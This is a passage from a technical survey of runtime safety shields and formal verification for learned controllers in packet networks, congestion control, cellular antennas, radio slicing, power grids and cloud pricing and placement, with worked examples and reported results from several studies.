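In *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) place a shield between the policy and the switch. The policy can be a neural network, a simple rule or an attacker, because the guarantee applies only to the action the shield lets through.

Time passes in short steps called ticks. If a queue holds q units of data, a units arrive and the switch removes s, the next queue length is

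q′ = max(0, q + a − s).

The switch removes data by sending it or by dropping it. The shield can't know a in advance, so it uses a declared upper bound A. To keep the queue at or below a cap Qmax whatever arrives within that bound, the shield requires

s ≥ q + A − Qmax.

A drift condition makes the queue start shrinking before it reaches the cap. Once q reaches a lower threshold Qhi, the shield requires s ≥ A + ε, so the queue loses at least ε per tick, or empties. The shield then projects the policy's proposed action onto the closest action that satisfies both conditions for every queue and fits the link's capacity. Dropping data carries a penalty, so the shield normally does it only when sending isn't enough.

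Suppose a link can send 10 units per tick and serves two queues, each capped at 9 units. The first queue has 8 units waiting and can receive up to 4 more this tick, while the second has 3 waiting and can receive up to 2 more. The policy proposes sending 1 unit from the first queue and 9 from the second. The first queue could then grow to 8 + 4 − 1 = 11 units, so the shield must send at least 3 units from it. The second queue doesn't need to send anything this tick. The closest safe action within the link's capacity is therefore to send 3 units from the first queue and 7 from the second.

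The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. The drift threshold is 8.5 except where stated, and ε is 0.5.

| Situation | Minimum for the first queue | Executed action |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reading | 3 | (3, 7) |
| Drift threshold of 8 | 4.5 | (4.5, 5.5) |
| First queue's reading may be 2 too low | 5 | (5, 5) |
| Scheduler may deliver only 80 percent of its target | 3.75 | (3.75, 6.25) |

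The cap condition checks only one tick ahead. Such a check failed on the five-job queue because the server could change its speed only gradually, but this link can switch all its capacity from one queue to another at once. With exact readings, the shield can therefore always find a suitable action if the arrival bounds and drift margins add up to no more than the link's capacity. In the example, they total 7 and the capacity is 10. If the arrival bounds were 7 and 5, the shield could certify actions for a while, but the queues might grow by 2 units per tick until no action met the caps. The safety theorem of Bilal and colleagues gives only a limited guarantee in this case, because it assumes that the shield finds a valid action at every tick.

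They also prove that the drift condition keeps the long-run average backlog finite. The proof uses the sum of the squared queue lengths, which tends to fall whenever the queues are long. For the two queues in the example, the formula limits the average total backlog to 459 units, but the caps already limit it to 18. The theorem therefore proves stability but doesn't give a useful estimate of delay.

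*Intervention-Assisted Policy Gradient Methods for Online Stochastic Queuing Network Optimization* (2024) obtains a similar stability result with a design closer to Simplex. The learned policy controls the network only while queue lengths are within a bounded region, and a policy known to be stable takes over outside it. This keeps the average backlog finite. The result gives a mathematical basis for fallbacks like the load balancer's, but it doesn't cap the length of any single queue.

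### Old readings and late actions

A switch's controller often receives queue lengths that are several ticks old. The shield corrects for this by adding the most that could have arrived since the reading and subtracting what the switch has sent. If a reading of 8 is two ticks old, up to 4 units arrived per tick, and the switch sent 3 per tick, the queue may now hold 8 + 8 − 6 = 10 units. This has the same effect as a reading that may be 2 too low, so the executed action is again (5, 5). With older readings, the shield must assume longer queues, so it overrides the policy more often.

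The action may also take effect late. Bilal and colleagues then estimate the queue length when it does by adding the bounds on arrivals during the delay and subtracting the removals already scheduled. This estimate can be too low, because a switch can't send data that hasn't arrived yet.

Suppose a queue is empty, a new action takes three ticks to apply, and the switch has already scheduled removals of 10, 0 and 0 units. If 4 units arrive per tick, most of the first tick's capacity goes unused, and the queue holds 8 units after three ticks. The formula gives 12 − 10 = 2. The shield would therefore treat service on the fourth tick as unnecessary, even though the queue could then reach 12 and exceed its cap of 9. Updating the estimate one tick at a time, and never letting it fall below zero, would fix this.

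A real scheduler may also send less than the shield's target, because it sends whole packets in batches. Bilal and colleagues therefore include a factor κ, the smallest share of the target that the scheduler reliably delivers. They suggest measuring this share over many ticks, taking a low value such as the 1st percentile, and subtracting a margin. Without the margin, the scheduler would fall short of κ in about one tick in a hundred.

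The arrival bound needs the same care. The most reliable bound comes from a contract that the network enforces, for example by limiting each customer to a fixed rate plus a fixed burst. Without one, the operator can use the 99th or 99.9th percentile of recent traffic, again with a margin. At a thousand ticks per second, traffic exceeds its 99.9th percentile about once a second, so the margin has to cover those bursts. A bound estimated this way is a forecast, so the guarantee holds only if future traffic stays within it.

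### When no action qualifies

The shield attaches a status to every action. "Certified" means that the action meets all the conditions, and "infeasible" means that no action does. Two other statuses mean that the arrival bound or the queue-length bound is missing. A separate flag marks a breach, when more data arrived than the declared arrival bound allowed. The switch can detect a breach only after the data has arrived, so an action certified at the start of a tick may lose its guarantee before the tick ends.

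If the conditions are infeasible, the shield still has to do something. It relaxes them by adding a shortfall for each queue, then minimises

(distance from the policy's proposal)² + α · (total shortfall).

Suppose two queues hold 8 units each, and up to 9 more units may arrive at the first and 7 at the second. To guarantee that both stay within their caps, the link would have to remove 8 units from the first and 6 from the second, but it can send only 10 in total and may not drop any. If the policy proposes sending 5 units from each, the shield carries out that action and reports shortfalls of 3 and 1, the most by which each queue could exceed its cap.

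The weight α matters when the proposal is bad. If the policy proposes (1, 9) and α is 1, the fallback sends only 1.25 units from the first queue, and the total shortfall is 6.75 instead of the minimum of 4. If α is 12 or more, the fallback sends (4, 6) and reaches the minimum. An operator who doesn't trust the policy should choose a large α.

If the switch could drop any amount of data, it could always meet the caps and this problem would disappear. But certification would then guarantee only a short queue, and customers might receive very little data. To prevent that, the operator can limit drops and reserve a minimum share of the link for important traffic.

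### Combining guarantees across a network

The output of one switch is the input of the next, so each shield needs a bound on what its neighbours may send. Bilal and colleagues have each switch publish such a bound without revealing how its policy works. For each queue, the bound is the smaller of the amount the switch plans to remove and the most data the queue could contain. In the example, the second queue may send 7 units but can contain at most 3 + 2 = 5, so the switch publishes a bound of (3, 5). If it forwards half of each kind of traffic to each of two neighbours, each neighbour adds (1.5, 2.5) to its own arrival bound.

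In a network without loops, these bounds propagate from switch to switch in a single pass. If every shield certifies its action at every tick and no bound is breached, all the queues stay below their caps. A breach at one switch invalidates the downstream guarantees that depend on that switch's bound.

The calculation assumes that a queue never sends more than its target. Weighted fair queuing, one of the scheduling methods that Bilal and colleagues propose to control, normally gives unused capacity to other queues. The second queue in the example can't use all 7 of its units, so the scheduler would give the spare 2 to the first queue, which could then send 5 units although its neighbours had planned for at most 3. The neighbours would detect this breach, whereas a hard limit on each queue's rate would prevent it.

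Loops are harder because each switch's bound depends on the others'. Suppose up to 4 units enter from outside and half of what a switch sends comes back to it. Starting from a return flow of 0, recalculating that flow repeatedly gives 2, 3, 3.5 and so on, approaching 4. If everything came back, the estimate would grow forever and no bound would exist. Bilal and colleagues prove that the calculation converges if the loop shrinks the bounds each time around, a requirement called a small-gain condition.

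### The shield in a simulator

Bilal and colleagues compared four controllers in a Python simulation with delayed measurements and actions:

- **Policy only** carries out every proposal.
- **Monitor only** does the same but raises an alarm when a proposal violates a condition.
- **Naive clipping** limits the action with a simple rule, without solving the projection.
- **The certified shield** carries out the closest action that meets the conditions.

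Direct execution and naive clipping reacted late, so the queues crossed their thresholds earlier and stayed above them longer. The shield reduced violations as long as valid actions existed. When the offered traffic exceeded the link's capacity, the shield reported more and more often that no valid action existed, and the queues still grew.

The researchers also tested the shield with three policies. It made little difference to one that served queues in proportion to their length, or to one that acted at random. The random policy's good results suggest that the test without an attacker was fairly easy. The third policy was designed to starve some queues, and the shield shortened the longest delays and restored most of the lost throughput. In another test, a poor policy served bulk traffic well but delayed urgent traffic until the shield reserved a minimum share of the link for the urgent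 queue.

Naive clipping's weakness also appears outside this simulation. *EnvelopeTC* (2026), a traffic controller, guarantees that its actions keep each sender's rate between a floor and a ceiling. According to its analysis, this doesn't guarantee the service level or the state of the whole network when measurements are old or two routing changes conflict.

Speed is the practical concern for a shield that runs every millisecond:

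| Queues | Average time per check | 95th percentile | Average share of a 1 ms tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 38.5 µs | 52.0 µs | 3.8% |
| 128 | 37.2 µs | 50.0 µs | 3.7% |
| 512 | 335.0 µs | 511.5 µs | 33.5% |

These times exclude running the policy, processing measurements and waiting for the switch to act. They also come from a fast method that works only for simple conditions. Service caps, reserved shares and several shared resources require a slower general solver. Bilal and colleagues didn't record which processor they used, and they call the timings preliminary.

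The test ran in a simulator, not on a Linux packet scheduler or a hardware switch. A simulated queue sends exactly the amount the shield specifies if enough data is available, so the experiment can't show how large κ is in practice. The results support the claim that the shield enforces its conditions on a simulated queue, but they don't show how often a real switch would satisfy the assumptions behind those conditions.

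### Searching a congestion controller for violations

A sender on the internet has less information than a switch. It can't observe the queues along the route or determine how much other senders will transmit. It detects congestion only through acknowledgements, which arrive at least one round trip after the packets are sent. The congestion controller, which decides how fast to send, therefore has no reliable q or A to use in a runtime check. Most work on certifying learned congestion controllers examines the policy in advance.

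*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) presents whiRL, a tool built for this purpose. Its main example is Aurora, a small neural network that takes recent delays and packet losses as input and raises or lowers the sending rate. To check k decisions in a row, whiRL makes k copies of the network and links them so that each copy's input is the previous copy's history shifted by one step, with a new measurement added. A solver then searches for inputs that break a stated rule. If it proves that none exist, the rule holds for k steps under every condition the model allows.

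| Network conditions | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Eventually change the rate | No violation found up to 10 steps |
| Excellent | Eventually raise the rate | Violated within 2 steps |
| At least half of packets lost | Lower the rate immediately | Violated in 1 step |
| At least half of packets lost | Eventually lower the rate | No violation up to 8 steps, then timed out |

"Excellent" here means no losses and a delay within 1 percent of the minimum. The second rule fails because Aurora can keep lowering its rate on such a network until it reaches the minimum rate, then stay there. For the last rule, checks of up to three steps took seconds, checks of seven or eight steps took hours, and a check of nine steps had not finished after 24 hours.

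Eliyahu and colleagues also checked Pensieve, the video policy, and found cases in which it streamed almost an entire short video at the lowest quality although the connection was fast. On slow connections, they found no case within eight steps in which it kept choosing too high a quality. DeepRM, which assigns jobs to a computing cluster, failed three of four rules, including two that forbid starting a job when the cluster is full.

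These failures don't necessarily occur in the original systems. Marabou, the verification program behind whiRL, couldn't handle Aurora's activation functions, so the researchers replaced them and retrained the network. They also made Pensieve and DeepRM deterministic. They note that some of the systems already have safeguards that override bad decisions. The model lets measurements change in ways that a real network may not, so a counterexample can be unrealistic. A proof doesn't have this problem because it covers the unrealistic cases as well.

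The eight-step check can't rule out a violation at a later step. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the approach with k-induction, which can prove a rule for runs of any length. The solver first shows that the rule holds for k steps from the start, then that any k consecutive steps obeying the rule must be followed by another that does. The method can fail to prove a true rule if the second part includes histories that never occur.

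### Checking whole ranges of inputs

Checking a rule for one kind of network reveals little about how the policy behaves elsewhere. In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) therefore check rules over wide ranges of inputs. Their tool, diffRL, compares two copies of a policy that receive slightly different inputs. For example, if the second copy observes a faster connection and all else is equal, it shouldn't choose a much lower video quality.

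Pensieve has six quality levels, so there are six ways for the quality to drop by three or more levels. For each pair of levels, the tool uses a solver to check whether any input can make the first copy choose one level and the second copy choose the other. If no such input exists for any of the six pairs, the rule holds throughout the range.

With ten minutes per question, the solvers answered most questions over the central 60 or 80 percent of each input's range, but they timed out much more often over the full range. If the six inputs that list the available qualities are fixed, the 80 percent setting covers only about 1.4 percent of the possible combinations of Pensieve's other 19 inputs (0.8¹⁹). That small region may contain most ordinary conditions, but a main reason for using verification instead of tests is to cover rare ones.

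Smaller networks were easier to verify. A Pensieve network with about 27,000 parameters earned nearly the same reward during training as one with 103,000, and the solvers left about 45 percent fewer questions about it unanswered. Further training sometimes made a network break a rule that the solvers had already proved it followed.

The most striking failure was in CMARS, a policy that divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users. In a lightly loaded network, changing the inputs by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised one group's allocation from 3 units to 29. Measurement noise could easily cause a change that small, and tests on ordinary traffic might never reveal the problem.

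### Rewarding a policy for what it can prove

Finding a violation doesn't repair the policy, and more training may not either. In tests by Eliyahu and colleagues, Aurora learned two of the four rules in the first of seven training episodes but never learned the other two, apparently because the reward did little to encourage them.

*Canopy*, a University of Texas method originally called C3, makes the proof part of the reward. It builds on Orca, a controller that combines a neural network with TCP Cubic, a standard congestion-control algorithm. Cubic makes frequent small adjustments to the congestion window, which limits how much unacknowledged data a sender may have in transit. The neural network periodically scales that window up or down. Orca can still be unsafe, because a bad adjustment from the neural network can override a good choice by Cubic.

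The C3 version trained one policy on two performance rules. If recent queuing delays are all at least 75 percent of the scale, the window must not grow, and if they are all at most 25 percent, it must not shrink. It trained a separate policy on a robustness rule, under which an error of up to 5 percent in the measured delay may change the window by at most 1 percent.

To test a rule, C3 gives the neural network an interval of delays and calculates an interval that must contain every output. This is fast, but the calculated interval can be wider than the true range of outputs. Suppose one part of the network passes on a value x between 0 and 1, and another part subtracts the same x. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two values as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. Dividing the input interval into five equal pieces narrows that range to between −0.2 and 0.2.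 C3 uses five pieces during training and 50 for evaluation.

A yes-or-no answer would give the learning program little to work with, so C3 scores how much of the output interval obeys the rule. If the window must not grow and the calculated change is between −3 and +1, the score is 0.75. Training then maximises

(1 − λ) · (ordinary reward) + λ · (proof score),

with λ set to 0.25 in the main experiments. Ordinary training made Orca's proof score fall while its reward rose, which is direct evidence that good average performance doesn't imply good worst-case behaviour.

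The researchers compared C3 with Orca on 18 synthetic network traces and four real ones. On average, the high-delay rule was fully proved for C3 at 50 to 66 percent of steps, and the low-delay rule at 62 to 71 percent. Orca's shares were about 2 to 6 times lower. The robustness rule was proved at 44 to 70 percent of steps for C3 and at less than 5 percent for Orca.

C3 also outperformed Orca in most respects. Its 95th-percentile delays were 7 to 38 percent lower than Orca's with small network buffers and 29 to 78 percent lower with large ones. But on highly variable links with large buffers, it used 7.5 percent less of the available bandwidth than Orca did. When the researchers added 5 percent noise to the measured delay, Orca's bandwidth use fell by up to 18 percent, while C3's fell by at most 2 percent. Raising λ to 0.75 cut C3's delays by a further 42 percent but reduced its bandwidth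 use by about 10 percent.

Each of C3's proofs covers a narrow case. During evaluation, C3 varies only the delay, within the range the rule covers, and holds every other input at its latest measured value. A certificate therefore applies to one moment in one recording, and about a third to a half of those moments have no certificate for the performance rules. The proof work also slowed training to about a fifth of its normal speed, but it adds no computation when the finished policy runs.

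### Before deployment or at every step

Certifying a policy in advance is most useful when the policy has to react faster than a shield can compute, or when a shield would need information that nobody can measure. Certification can also improve the policy, as C3's lower delays show. A runtime shield doesn't improve a bad policy, so it has to keep correcting it at every time step.

A proof about the policy holds only for the network behaviour included in the model. Venkat Arun, who works on verifying congestion control at the University of Texas, recommends nondeterministic network models, which list what a network may do without assigning probabilities. Such a model plays the same role as the opponent in a worst-case shield. The rules checked by whiRL and C3 describe how the policy responds to measurements, and none of them limits the length of a queue, which also depends on other senders.

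A runtime shield checks each action the switch is about to take, regardless of which neural network chose it. This makes it the better choice for a policy that keeps learning after deployment, because a proof that takes hours can't be redone after every update. But the shield needs fresh measurements and a valid bound on packet arrivals, and an attacker or a sudden shift in traffic can invalidate that bound without warning.

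A shield could enforce C3's rule for high delays with a single comparison at every step: if the recent delays are all above the limit, it cancels any increase in the window. This would take less computation and be more reliable than training a network to obey the rule, though the training may still produce better decisions the rest of the time. The robustness rule concerns what the policy would have done with slightly different measurements, so a shield that examines only the chosen action can't check it. Limiting how fast the window may change would mask the policy's sensitivity to those differences, but it would also slow the response to real congestion.

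A runtime check suits a cap on queue length, because whether the queue stays below the cap depends on its current length and on traffic the policy doesn't control. The choice of method also depends on which device makes the decision. A shield is practical at a switch, which can measure its own queues, while a distant sender benefits more from advance certification. This division is based on how the methods work, because none of these studies tests both on the same controller.

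Certifying each action can also be combined with certifying the policy, as in the verification-guided shields for robots, which run only where a proof is missing. ReGuard's rules work similarly, but without a proof. Hè and colleagues derive these rules for the congestion controller Sage by running it and three standard algorithms, Cubic, BBR and NewReno, in synchronised copies of the same emulated network. They do this before deployment, so the sender doesn't have to run the other algorithms alongside Sage.

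## Cellular networks, power grids and cloud capacity: shields tested in simulators

The effects of tilting an antenna, disconnecting a power line or changing the price of computing time depend on how radio waves, electric currents or customers respond. An operator can't predict them with a sum, the way a switch can add the data in its queues to what may still arrive. Researchers have instead based shields on comparison with a trusted controller, models learned from data, a grid simulator, a formula for customer demand or a short list of fixed rules, and have tested all of them in simulation.

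### Antenna tilt: no worse than the old controller

Mobile operators can remotely change an antenna's downtilt, the angle at which its beam points below the horizon. A steeper tilt strengthens the signal near the mast and reduces interference with neighbouring cells, but phones further away may lose coverage. Operators usually adjust the tilt using rules written by experts. Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues (2020), in *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report that the risk of degraded service had kept reinforcement learning for this task out of real networks. To reduce that risk, they trained a policy only on records from an existing controller and made it copy that controller wherever the records contained too few examples of an action.

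In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation*, Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues (2020) instead put a shield around a policy that keeps learning. The policy proposes to raise, lower or keep each cell's antenna tilt. The researchers, most at the telecoms company Ericsson, call an action safe if it performs at least as well as the one a baseline would choose. A baseline is a controller whose results the operator already accepts. They used two, an existing rule-based algorithm and a neural network trained on records of past adjustments.

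Another neural network predicts the coverage, capacity and radio interference that each proposal would produce, and the shield then carries out the proposal with the best prediction. This is a looser form of shielding than minimum interference, because the shield overrules the policy whenever the baseline's choice looks slightly better, even if the policy's choice would have done no harm.

In a simulated city network with 21 cells and 2,000 phones, an unshielded policy began well below the baseline, while the shielded policy stayed close to the baseline from the start and soon did slightly better. A predictor trained on records from a real network worked about as well as one trained on simulated data.

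Aumayr and colleagues also tested shifting control gradually from the baseline to the learned policy, without making predictions. The baseline acts with probability k, which starts near 1, and the policy acts the rest of the time. Every two episodes, k falls by 0.1 if the average reward is at least as high as in the previous two. This also avoided the early losses, but it doesn't check individual actions, and at k = 0.9 a barely trained policy makes one decision in ten. The rule also compares the reward only with recent rewards, not with the baseline's reward. Because k never rises, the baseline doesn't return if traffic changes after the policy has taken over.

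Both methods need a baseline that is known to be safe. An operator who has used the same tilt rules for years has one, but the operator of a new kind of network may not.

### Antenna tilt: checking written rules

Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Safe RAN control*, a second study from Ericsson, let a network engineer state the requirement in temporal logic. Their shield works in five steps:

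1. Train a policy in a simulator and record each state, action and next state.
2. Keep only the measurements that the rule mentions, and sort their values into a few ranges.
3. Use the records to build a small MDP.
4. Combine the MDP with an automaton for the opposite of the rule, and search for runs that break the rule.
5. Block an action if it has a 10 percent chance of leading to such a run.

The second step keeps the model small, since the full state contains between 15 and 45 measurements. But a measurement that isn't in the rule may still help predict one that is. The researchers leave to future work how much accuracy the model loses by omitting such measurements.

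Under a rule about coverage, interference and signal strength relative to noise, the shield raised the share of safe states from 76 to 81.6 percent. The total reward rose by 68.5 percent, probably because coverage and interference also count towards it. Under another rule, the number of unsafe states fell from 994 to 639. These gains are useful, but the shield still left almost a fifth of states unsafe under the first rule, which is far from a worst-case guarantee. The 10 percent threshold applies to each action separately, so risk can accumulate. The model is also only an estimate. Nikou and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold, but if no action then satisfies the rule, an engineer has to relax it by trial and error.

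One of their rules also shows how easily a specification can go wrong. In English, it requires that the antenna "never overshoots", meaning that its signal never reaches too far into other cells. The printed formula uses F ("eventually") instead of G ("always"), so an antenna that overshoots all day but stops once would satisfy it. This may be a misprint, but a model checker given this formula would enforce it as written.

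### Dividing radio capacity with a learned delay model

A base station can also divide its capacity into slices, each reserved for one kind of service. *SafeSlice* (Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein, 2025) simulates a station with slices for video, voice calls and virtual-reality games. Every 100 milliseconds, the policy receives each slice's share of recent traffic and sets the percentage of capacity each slice gets. An allocation is unsafe if the average delay for game users exceeds a limit, normally 10 milliseconds.

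Nobody has an exact formula for that delay, so the researchers trained a model to predict it from the traffic shares, the proposed allocation and the previous delay. If the predicted delay exceeds the limit, the shield searches a list of allocations for the closest one that the model predicts to be safe.

This projection resembles that of the learned safety layer for robots, but it doesn't assume that an action has a linear effect. The operator can also change the limit without retraining the delay model, because the shield uses the limit only to check the model's predictions.

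Nagib and colleagues tested the method with familiar and unfamiliar traffic, and with the original delay limit and a tighter one of 5 milliseconds. The method had far fewer violations than an unshielded policy in all four combinations, and up to 93.24 percent fewer than the baselines overall. A policy trained with a cost constraint did well only in conditions like those it was trained in. The unshielded policy used the least capacity but broke the delay limits.

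The shield did relatively worse when the limit was tighter, which may be because the model's errors were large compared with that limit. On test data with delays between 0 and 50 milliseconds, its typical error (root mean square) was 4.42 milliseconds. If errors of that size followed a bell curve at every delay, the actual delay would exceed the 10-millisecond limit about 41 percent of the time when the model predicted 9 milliseconds. The real errors are probably smaller at short delays, since the shield did much better than this. Nagib and colleagues also report that a perfect predictor would have performed about the same, though they omit the figures.

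Good average accuracy still can't give a strict guarantee, because it doesn't limit the error for any particular allocation. The search can also favour allocations whose delay the model underestimates. Suppose two allocations would both cause a delay of 12 milliseconds, and the model predicts 13 for the first and 9 for the second. The shield rejects the first and accepts the second, even though the second prediction is much less accurate. A safety margin based on fresh test data would help, but only as long as future traffic resembles that data. The published algorithm also doesn't specify what to do if every allocation fails the check.

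### Simulating the power grid one step ahead

Electricity follows known physical laws, so a shield for a power grid can calculate the effect of an action instead of learning it from records. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) does this in Grid2Op, a widely used grid simulator. The policy changes the grid's layout, mainly by disconnecting lines. The safety measure is line loading, the flow through a line divided by the most it can carry without overheating. An action is unsafe if the simulator predicts a loading above 1.0 on any line at the next step. Overloads matter because when one line fails, its power shifts to other lines, which may then fail too.

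The paper gives two different accounts of how the shield replaces a blocked action. In the main text, the shield searches a small set of prepared actions for a safe one that changes as few controls as possible. In the appendix, the limit is 0.98 and the shield replaces the blocked action with doing nothing. The paper also still contains a placeholder note about inserting its figures, so its results call for some caution.

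In the hardest test, Malik forced a line out of service on a small grid. Each run could last 200 steps, and the results are averages over 20 runs:

| Controller | Steps completed | Peak loading | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 50 | 1.21 | None |
| Ordinary policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield kept the grid running about three times as long, but the average peak loading was still above the limit. A filter on the policy's actions can't prevent an overload that the outage itself causes. Doing nothing is a poor fallback after an outage because it may be the most dangerous choice.

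The two-level policy, which first chooses a goal for the grid's layout, did much better. Its shield intervened only about once every four runs, so the policy itself probably accounts for most of the improvement. The shield's contribution is unclear because Malik doesn't report results for this policy without the shield under the same outages.

Malik also moved the policies to a much larger grid without retraining them. Every version completed all 200 steps. The ordinary policy without a shield had an average peak loading of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the two-level policy with a shield. The policies transferred well, but the test gives little evidence for the shield because the unshielded policy was already safe.

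### Why one step is not enough

A shield that simulates only one step ahead can let the grid reach a state with no safe action, even if the simulation is perfect. Suppose three identical lines together carry 180 megawatts to a city and each can carry 100, so each is loaded to 0.6 of its capacity. The policy proposes disconnecting one line, and the shield permits it because the other two would be loaded to 0.9.

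Demand then rises to 210 megawatts, and the two remaining lines reach a loading of 1.05. According to the appendix, the policy can only do nothing or disconnect a line. Disconnecting another would put all 210 megawatts on the last one, for a loading of 2.1. Both choices are unsafe, although three connected lines would have carried the demand at a loading of 0.7.

A worst-case shield that allowed for 210 megawatts would have blocked the first disconnection, just as the queue's shield kept the server from slowing down too early. Simulating two steps would also catch this case, but only if the forecast included the rise in demand. The predictive shields for robots solve the problem by checking that a fallback manoeuvre ends in a state that is safe indefinitely, but the grid shield has no such check. Malik acknowledges that slow-developing overloads require looking further ahead, and that a real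 grid would need a fast and reliable substitute for the simulator.

### Pricing computing time so that a backlog can drain

Unlike the load balancer described earlier, which could not turn requests away, a cloud platform can discourage them by raising its price. In *A Stackelberg Game Framework with Drainability Guardrails for Pricing and Scaling*, Yan, Yorulmaz and colleagues (2026) study a platform that rents out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. At each step the policy sets a price and a target for GPU capacity, and customers decide how much work to submit.

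Some customers submit less work as the wait grows, which relieves the queue. Others don't mind waiting and respond only to the price. If they alone submit more work than the GPUs can finish, the backlog grows forever, even after everyone else has left. To let it drain, the platform needs

Λ₀(P) < S · μ,

where Λ₀(P) is the demand from the patient customers at price P, S is the active capacity, and μ is the work that one unit of capacity finishes per step. In the example that Yan and colleagues simulate, μ is 0.8 and Λ₀(P) works out as 5.6/P − 0.5.

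The shield keeps a margin of 5 percent of capacity. If the policy's price is too low, the shield raises it just enough to meet the condition:

| Active capacity | Work finished per step | Lowest permitted price |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.77 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 4.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | None (the maximum price is 6) |

With two units active, a price of 2 would bring in 2.3 units of work per step from the patient customers alone, and the backlog would grow by at least 0.7. The shield therefore sets the price at 2.77. It also accounts for planned cuts in capacity. If the policy requests a cut from two units to one, about 1.8 will still be active at the next step, so the shield uses 1.8 in its calculation and sets the price at 3.00. If no price is high enough, it sets the maximum price and requests the maximum capacity, but this is not guaranteed to work.

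In the simulations, unsafe steps fell to zero and the average return was 339, compared with 31 for an unshielded policy. The shield also greatly reduced the number of training runs in which the backlog reached the model's maximum of 50. This is better evidence that the shield helps than the drop in unsafe steps, because Yan and colleagues count a step as unsafe if it breaks the shield's own condition.

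The proof covers only large backlogs. With two units active and a price of 2.77, the guarantee starts at a backlog of about 19, when the last impatient customers have stopped submitting work. The estimated wait is then about 11 time units, which exceeds the limits of three of the four impatient groups (4, 6 and 10). Above that backlog, the queue shrinks by 0.08 per step, so it would take about 260 steps to fall from 40 to 19. The shield keeps the backlog from growing endlessly, but it doesn't ensure that the platform meets its response-time targets.

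The researchers also tested a burst in which every customer's willingness to pay tripled for 30 steps. The backlog rose towards the maximum without the shield, but stayed bounded and recovered with it. But they gave the shield the new demand values as soon as the burst began. A shield still using the old values would have allowed a price of 2.77 with two units active. The patient customers would then have submitted about 5.6 units of work per step against a capacity of 1.6, and an empty queue would have reached 50 in about 13 steps. A real platform would have to detect the change from its own data, and would also face random demand, which the proof does not cover.

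### Fixed rules for programs written by a language model

*HELIOS* (Ding and Wang, 2026) places services on machines rented from three cloud providers. Spot machines cost much less than ordinary ones, but the provider can take them back at any time. Anthropic's Claude, a language model, writes short control programs, a simulator scores them over several rounds, and only the best program goes into use. Asking the model to make every decision for 200 services would cost more than the machines.

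Every five minutes, the program ranks the possible machines for each service that needs one and may propose moving others. Five fixed rules limit what it can do:

- A machine accepts a service only if it has room for the capacity reserved for that service.
- Premium services never run on spot machines.
- At most 5 percent of services move in one step.
- A service stays in place for at least 30 minutes before a move, and for another 30 minutes after it.
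- The system drops or adjusts any proposal that breaks a rule, and treats a crash of the program as no proposal.

The proof is short because the surrounding software enforces the rules. For example, before the program ranks the options for a premium service, the software removes spot machines from the list, as a pre-shield would. Ranking cannot add them back, so the rule holds even if the program is malicious.

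A program can follow the rules and still perform badly. One candidate used a standard technique to save money, moving services off lightly used machines. It broke no rules, but it made 2,052 moves in a run, and services were down or overloaded 61 percent of the time. It was rejected before deployment because of its low score.

Ding and Wang then removed all the rules from the winning program and raised the rate at which providers took back spot machines. The table gives the total cost and the share of time in which premium services were down or overloaded:

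| Interruption rate | Cost with rules | Premium failures with rules | Cost without rules | Premium failures without rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $731 | 0.17% | $219 | 0.18% |
| 4 times normal | $691 | 0.17% | $146 | 0.16% |
| 10 times normal | $1,412 | 0.17% | $825 | 97.68% |

At the normal rate, removing the rules cut the bill by 70 percent with almost no effect on reliability. A manager who saw only those results could easily conclude that the rules wasted money.

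The collapse at ten times the normal interruption rate probably came mostly from the program itself, which kept moving services to escape the risk and interrupted them each time. The spot machine interruptions alone can't explain it. A machine that normally lasts seven days would last about 17 hours, and a restart takes about ten minutes, so downtime would be roughly 1 percent. If the moves did most of the damage, the limits on moving mattered more than the ban on spot machines, but the test doesn't separate their effects.

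The winning program also had the lowest combined total of spending and failures on three sets of workload records that were not used to develop it. The competing controllers ran under the same rules, so this result is evidence that the program is better, but not that the rules help. The simulator also uses fixed times for starting and moving services, while these times vary in real clouds.

### What each judgement can get wrong

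| Basis of the judgement | Example | Typical source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted baseline | Antenna tilt, Aumayr and colleagues | The baseline does badly in new conditions |
| Model learned from data | Antenna tilt, Nikou and colleagues; radio slices, Nagib and colleagues | A wrong estimate, especially in unfamiliar conditions |
| Simulator | Power grid, Malik | A danger beyond the next step, or a difference from the real grid |
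| Exact formula | GPU prices, Yan and colleagues | Customers don't behave as the formula assumes |
| Fixed rule | Cloud placement, Ding and Wang | A harm that no rule covers |

The guarantees that transfer most easily to a real system are the least informative about what its users experience. The ban on spot machines for premium services would hold in a real cloud if the software is correct, because it concerns only the controller's own actions, but it doesn't ensure that those services stay up. A limit on delay or line loading is much closer to what users care about, but whether an action meets it depends on conditions outside the controller, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the model of those conditions.

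A trusted baseline is useful when nobody can write down a limit, since the standard "no worse than last year's controller" doesn't require a definition of good coverage. The different bases can also be combined. For example, a tilt controller could use a learned predictor for its choices and a fixed limit on how far any antenna may move in an hour, which would limit the damage from a bad prediction before someone noticed.

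### From the simulator to a live network

None of these studies ran its shield on a live network, grid or cloud. The tilt predictor trained on real network records came closest. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, that trial-and-error learning for cellular control usually takes place in simulators, emulators or controlled testbeds. Some testbeds are fairly realistic. One at Michigan State University has seven commercial radio units and more than 20 smartphones.

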